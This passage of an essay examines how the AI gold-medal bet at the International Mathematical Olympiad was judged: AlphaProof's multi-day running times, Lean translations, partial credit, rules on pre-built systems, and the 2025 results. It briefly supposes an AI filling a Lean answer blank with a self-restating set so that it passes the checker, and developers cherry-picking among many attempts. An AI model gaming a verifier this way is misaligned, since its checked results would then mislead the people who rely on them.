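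Other people thought the time limit was a technicality because DeepMind could have spread the work over more computers. How far that is true depends on what AlphaProof was doing for three days. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025), the Nature paper on AlphaProof, gives the times that DeepMind's announcement left vague. P1, P2 and P6 each took two to three days of self-training on variations of the problem. The problem solved "within minutes" was therefore P4, and Axios was wrong to count it among the three problems AlphaProof solved. Only P4 was solved within 4.5 hours, so under the contest's time limit the score would be 7 points instead of 28.

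To meet the 4.5-hour limit, AlphaProof would have had to work 11 to 16 times as fast. Some of the work splits up easily, because many computers can try different proofs at once. But the training has to happen partly in order, since later attempts build on what the model learned from earlier ones. If a fraction s of a three-day run has to happen in order, the run takes at least 72s hours, however many computers DeepMind adds. That is within the limit only if s is at most 6.25%, and nobody in the argument had a figure for s.

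A shortage of chips probably did not cause the delay. In tests on older problems, the largest budget in the Nature paper was 500 chip-days per problem. Using that much computation within 4.5 hours would take about 2,700 chips per problem, and AlphaProof's main training used the equivalent of 4,000 chips for 20 days. The contest budget may have been different. But if DeepMind had the hardware and still took days, the most likely reason is that adding chips does not speed the method up well, which supports van Doorn. Hubert and colleagues also list the multi-day running time as a limitation and say more efficient methods are needed.

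### Translation into Lean

A Manifold user called Balasar made a more serious charge. The contest's P6 asks for the smallest possible bound on the number of values, but the Lean theorem that DeepMind published already contains the answer, 2. If AlphaProof had started from that theorem, it would have skipped part of the problem.

Gowers, who had marked the solutions, corrected this, explaining that the program was not told what to prove and first had to narrow down several hundred guesses. The published theorem shows the answer because it is the version with the blank filled in. One person who had repeated Balasar's charge then mostly withdrew it. Buzzard had also confirmed in Wieser's thread that the system had to find the answers, adding, "Otherwise I would have been ripping the claim to shreds."

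Leaving the answer blank creates a different problem, which Myers illustrates in *IMO Lean formalization conventions* with a made-up question: for which positive whole numbers n are there positive whole numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ? The real answer is 1 and 2, and proving it means proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But an AI could fill the blank with "the set of all n for which such numbers exist". It would then only have to prove that this set equals itself, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. A person therefore has to check that the answer doesn't just restate the question, even when a computer has checked the proof.

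Myers, DeepMind's other marker, also criticised how its Lean statements were written. They put everything into a single theorem and turned the problem's definitions into assumptions, where he would have kept the definitions separate. He did not say this made the problems easier, but he argued that anyone setting such a challenge should publish the translation rules well in advance, so that no entrant benefits from a style it prefers. In 2024, DeepMind's own experts wrote the statements after the problems came out.

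Before the 2025 contest, Christiano proposed in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that translations be judged by whether they would help a human contestant. The translation had to stay close to the original wording, and if the problem asked for an answer, the AI had to find it. DeepMind's 2024 translations seem to pass. The issue Myers raised about definitions would make little difference to a student reading the problem.

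### Partial credit

Christiano also kept the Grand Challenge's rule that incomplete solutions earn nothing. The IMO sets its thresholds from contestants' totals, which include partial credit, but under Christiano's rule an AI's total is always a multiple of 7. An AI would therefore need to solve four problems to meet a threshold of 28, and five to meet any threshold from 29 to 35.

He was more relaxed about how to mark a complete solution. He did not want to argue over 6 points versus 7, and he expected to accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. If it was really unclear whether the solutions were good enough, he would resolve the market to his own probability that they would get full marks on enough problems for gold. To estimate this, he would imagine a capable team leader arguing the AI's case before the jury, but he would be pessimistic about proofs too long for any contestant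 to have written.

AlphaProof's strange proofs raised this question in a mild form. In Wieser's thread, Van Doorn wondered whether a student would get full marks for starting Problem 2 with a pointless induction on the number 12. Van Doorn thought so, because IMO markers forgive a lot of nonsense if the right argument is also there.

### Later models and old problems

In early 2025 a trader called AdamK wanted someone to test OpenAI's new reasoning models on the 2024 problems, without waiting for the next contest. Another trader, Eric Neyman, asked on Manifold whether AdamK agreed that this could not settle the 2025 market. AdamK disagreed, pointing out that the original bet had named every contest from 2022 to 2025 and that Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". AdamK thought a gold score within the time limit should count if OpenAI could confirm that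 its model had never seen the problems.

Neyman replied that the bet was about an AI built before the contest, and bought Ṁ10,000 of NO. Neyman thought the market would clearly have to resolve NO if, for example, OpenAI's o3 won gold on the 2024 problems but no model built before the 2025 contest won gold there. Another trader explained that the rule made sense because a model trained after a contest might simply reproduce published solutions it had read.

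Christiano sided with Neyman and said he would judge only on the 2025 contest. AdamK's reading could have mattered for the 2024 market as well, because OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. If o3 had achieved a gold score on that July's problems before the end of the year, YES holders could have argued that it counted.

Christiano explained in a later comment what "built before the IMO" meant. The developers had to have written the software, had the computers in place and chosen which version to run. They could not try a hundred systems, or make a hundred attempts with one system, and report only the one that won gold. A system with a 3% chance of gold would win at least once in 100 independent attempts about 95% of the time. But one system could divide its computing power among 100 approaches if an automatic rule chose between them. AlphaProof's self-training during the contest would presumably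 be allowed too, since it was part of the program.

Christiano would give the developers the benefit of the doubt if the attempt took place within a week of the contest and there was no clear sign that they had adjusted the system after a failure. He would be more suspicious of a later attempt.

The user jack's market on the 2025 contest was looser because it did not require the system to be final before the contest. The AI still could not see the problems before its attempt, and reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest. One trader objected that developers could read the problems and then make small changes to suit them. Another thought that if developers tried enough versions of AlphaProof, one would very likely succeed by chance. jack doubted that any number of versions would solve the combinatorics problems, but was happy to call a collection of versions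 an AI system if it could do so within the time limit, with no person choosing between the versions.

### Open code

The Grand Challenge's open-source rule would have dealt with most of these suspicions. If the code is public before the first day, anyone can check that the developers did not change it after seeing the problems. One of jack's critics wrote that without such a rule, "we'd just be taking the AI developer's word for it."

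jack answered that most companies keep their models closed and may never release them, so requiring open code would exclude real successes. jack wanted rules under which DeepMind's 2024 result would have counted as silver if it had met the time limit, and knew of no check that would allow this and also catch the cheating the critics had in mind. One critic conceded that this made strict criteria hard to use. That seems right. AlphaProof was closed, and in 2024 the open-source rule would have excluded the best result anyone had.

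Christiano did not require open code either, but he did require some information about running time. If a company would not say how long its system had run, and the design seemed to benefit from a lot of computing, he would assume it had taken more than 4.5 hours. If the company gave times only for the solved problems, he would assume the system had divided its time equally among the problems it had not yet solved. For example, an AI that solves P4 almost instantly has 2.25 hours for each of the day's other two problems. It would get credit for solving one of them in two hours, but not in three unless it had its own method for dividing up the time.

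### Who decides

Even with detailed criteria, the 2025 market depended on what Christiano and Yudkowsky would say, since an acknowledgment from either was enough for YES. Christiano's original statement was about an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky's was about technical capability, which left room for a later attempt. Christiano commented that if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on a late-2025 attempt at that year's problems, "I don't love it but it's not crazy". The market would then probably resolve YES, even though Christiano thought his own prediction had come true.

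Traders saw that the bet could be hard to settle. One asked what would happen if an AI won gold but neither man commented and nobody knew how much computing time or how many attempts it had used. Someone replied that this was unlikely and suggested waiting for more information. Another trader warned against relying too much on markets about how particular people will settle a bet, since the result would be "underspecified and significantly based on vibes". A third worried that one of the men would admit he had lost by the letter of the bet but claim to be right in spirit.

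The cash-prize version was cancelled amid these arguments, resolving N/A on 9 December 2024. A trader who asked why it had closed was told on Manifold that the site had added it "in haste" and would try to write a more robust one. The play-money market continued with the same wording, and Christiano didn't give his detailed criteria until the following year.

### The 2024 run under the 2025 rules

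Neither Christiano's criteria nor jack's rules applied to the 2024 contest, but it is easy to judge DeepMind's run by them.

| Condition | Christiano | jack | DeepMind's 2024 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Five complete solutions | 29 points | Fails both: four solutions, 28 points |
| Time | 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Same | Fails both: only P4 was fast enough |
| Translation by people | Allowed if it would not help a contestant | Allowed | Passes both |
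| Finding the answers | The AI must do it | No separate rule | Passes |
| System final before the contest | Required | Not required | Probably passes |
| Date of the result | Benefit of the doubt for one week | Within one month | Passes both: announced on 25 July |

If AlphaProof had also solved P5, again in three days, the run would have scored 35, well above the gold cutoff, and satisfied Christiano's rule on complete solutions. But P4 would still have been the only problem solved within 4.5 hours, so the run would have failed both sets of rules by a wide margin.

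That fifth solution would have led to a real dispute over the 2024 market. Its terms came from Austin's market, which mentions the Grand Challenge's time controls, so Bailey would have had good grounds for NO. YES holders could have pointed to Yudkowsky's phrase about technical capability, which does not mention time. If Yudkowsky had acknowledged the run as a win, the 2025 market would have resolved YES by its own rule, and Bailey would have had to explain why an almost identical question should resolve differently. Van Doorn would presumably still have said NO to bronze for the same reason, despite the gold-medal score.

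### The 2025 contest

A copy of the 2025 market from 12 July 2025, just before the contest, shows it at 45%, down from 81–85% in January. Christiano's criteria, which excluded partial credit and late attempts, may partly explain the drop. Another possible reason is that no AI model did well at first on that spring's US olympiad, according to Epoch AI.

Later that month, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported scoring 35 points, just enough for gold, with proofs written in ordinary language within the time limit. Both had solved the same five problems. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes Google's system as a general-purpose language model that worked directly from the official problem texts and explored several possible solutions at once. Google had trained it further on mathematical reasoning, given it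 a collection of good solutions to other problems, and added general tips on IMO problems to its instructions. According to Willison, neither company's model used tools or the internet.

Most of the old disputes no longer mattered. Nobody had translated the problems into Lean, so no formal statement could give away an answer. The models had solved five problems completely, so partial credit was irrelevant. Each company's model also had only one submission.

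Outsiders still could not check how the systems had been built or run. IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions by the same criteria as the students', but Luong and Lockhart note that the coordinators did not review the system or the process behind it. Christiano had said in advance that he would trust a company that made its attempt promptly.

After OpenAI's announcement, a commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that the market had jumped to 93%. The commenter did not think the result met the bet's standards yet, but called it close to a win for Yudkowsky. The market then resolved YES, with Christiano confirming. A year later, two Chinese companies said their AI models had scored 100% on the 2026 problems, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).
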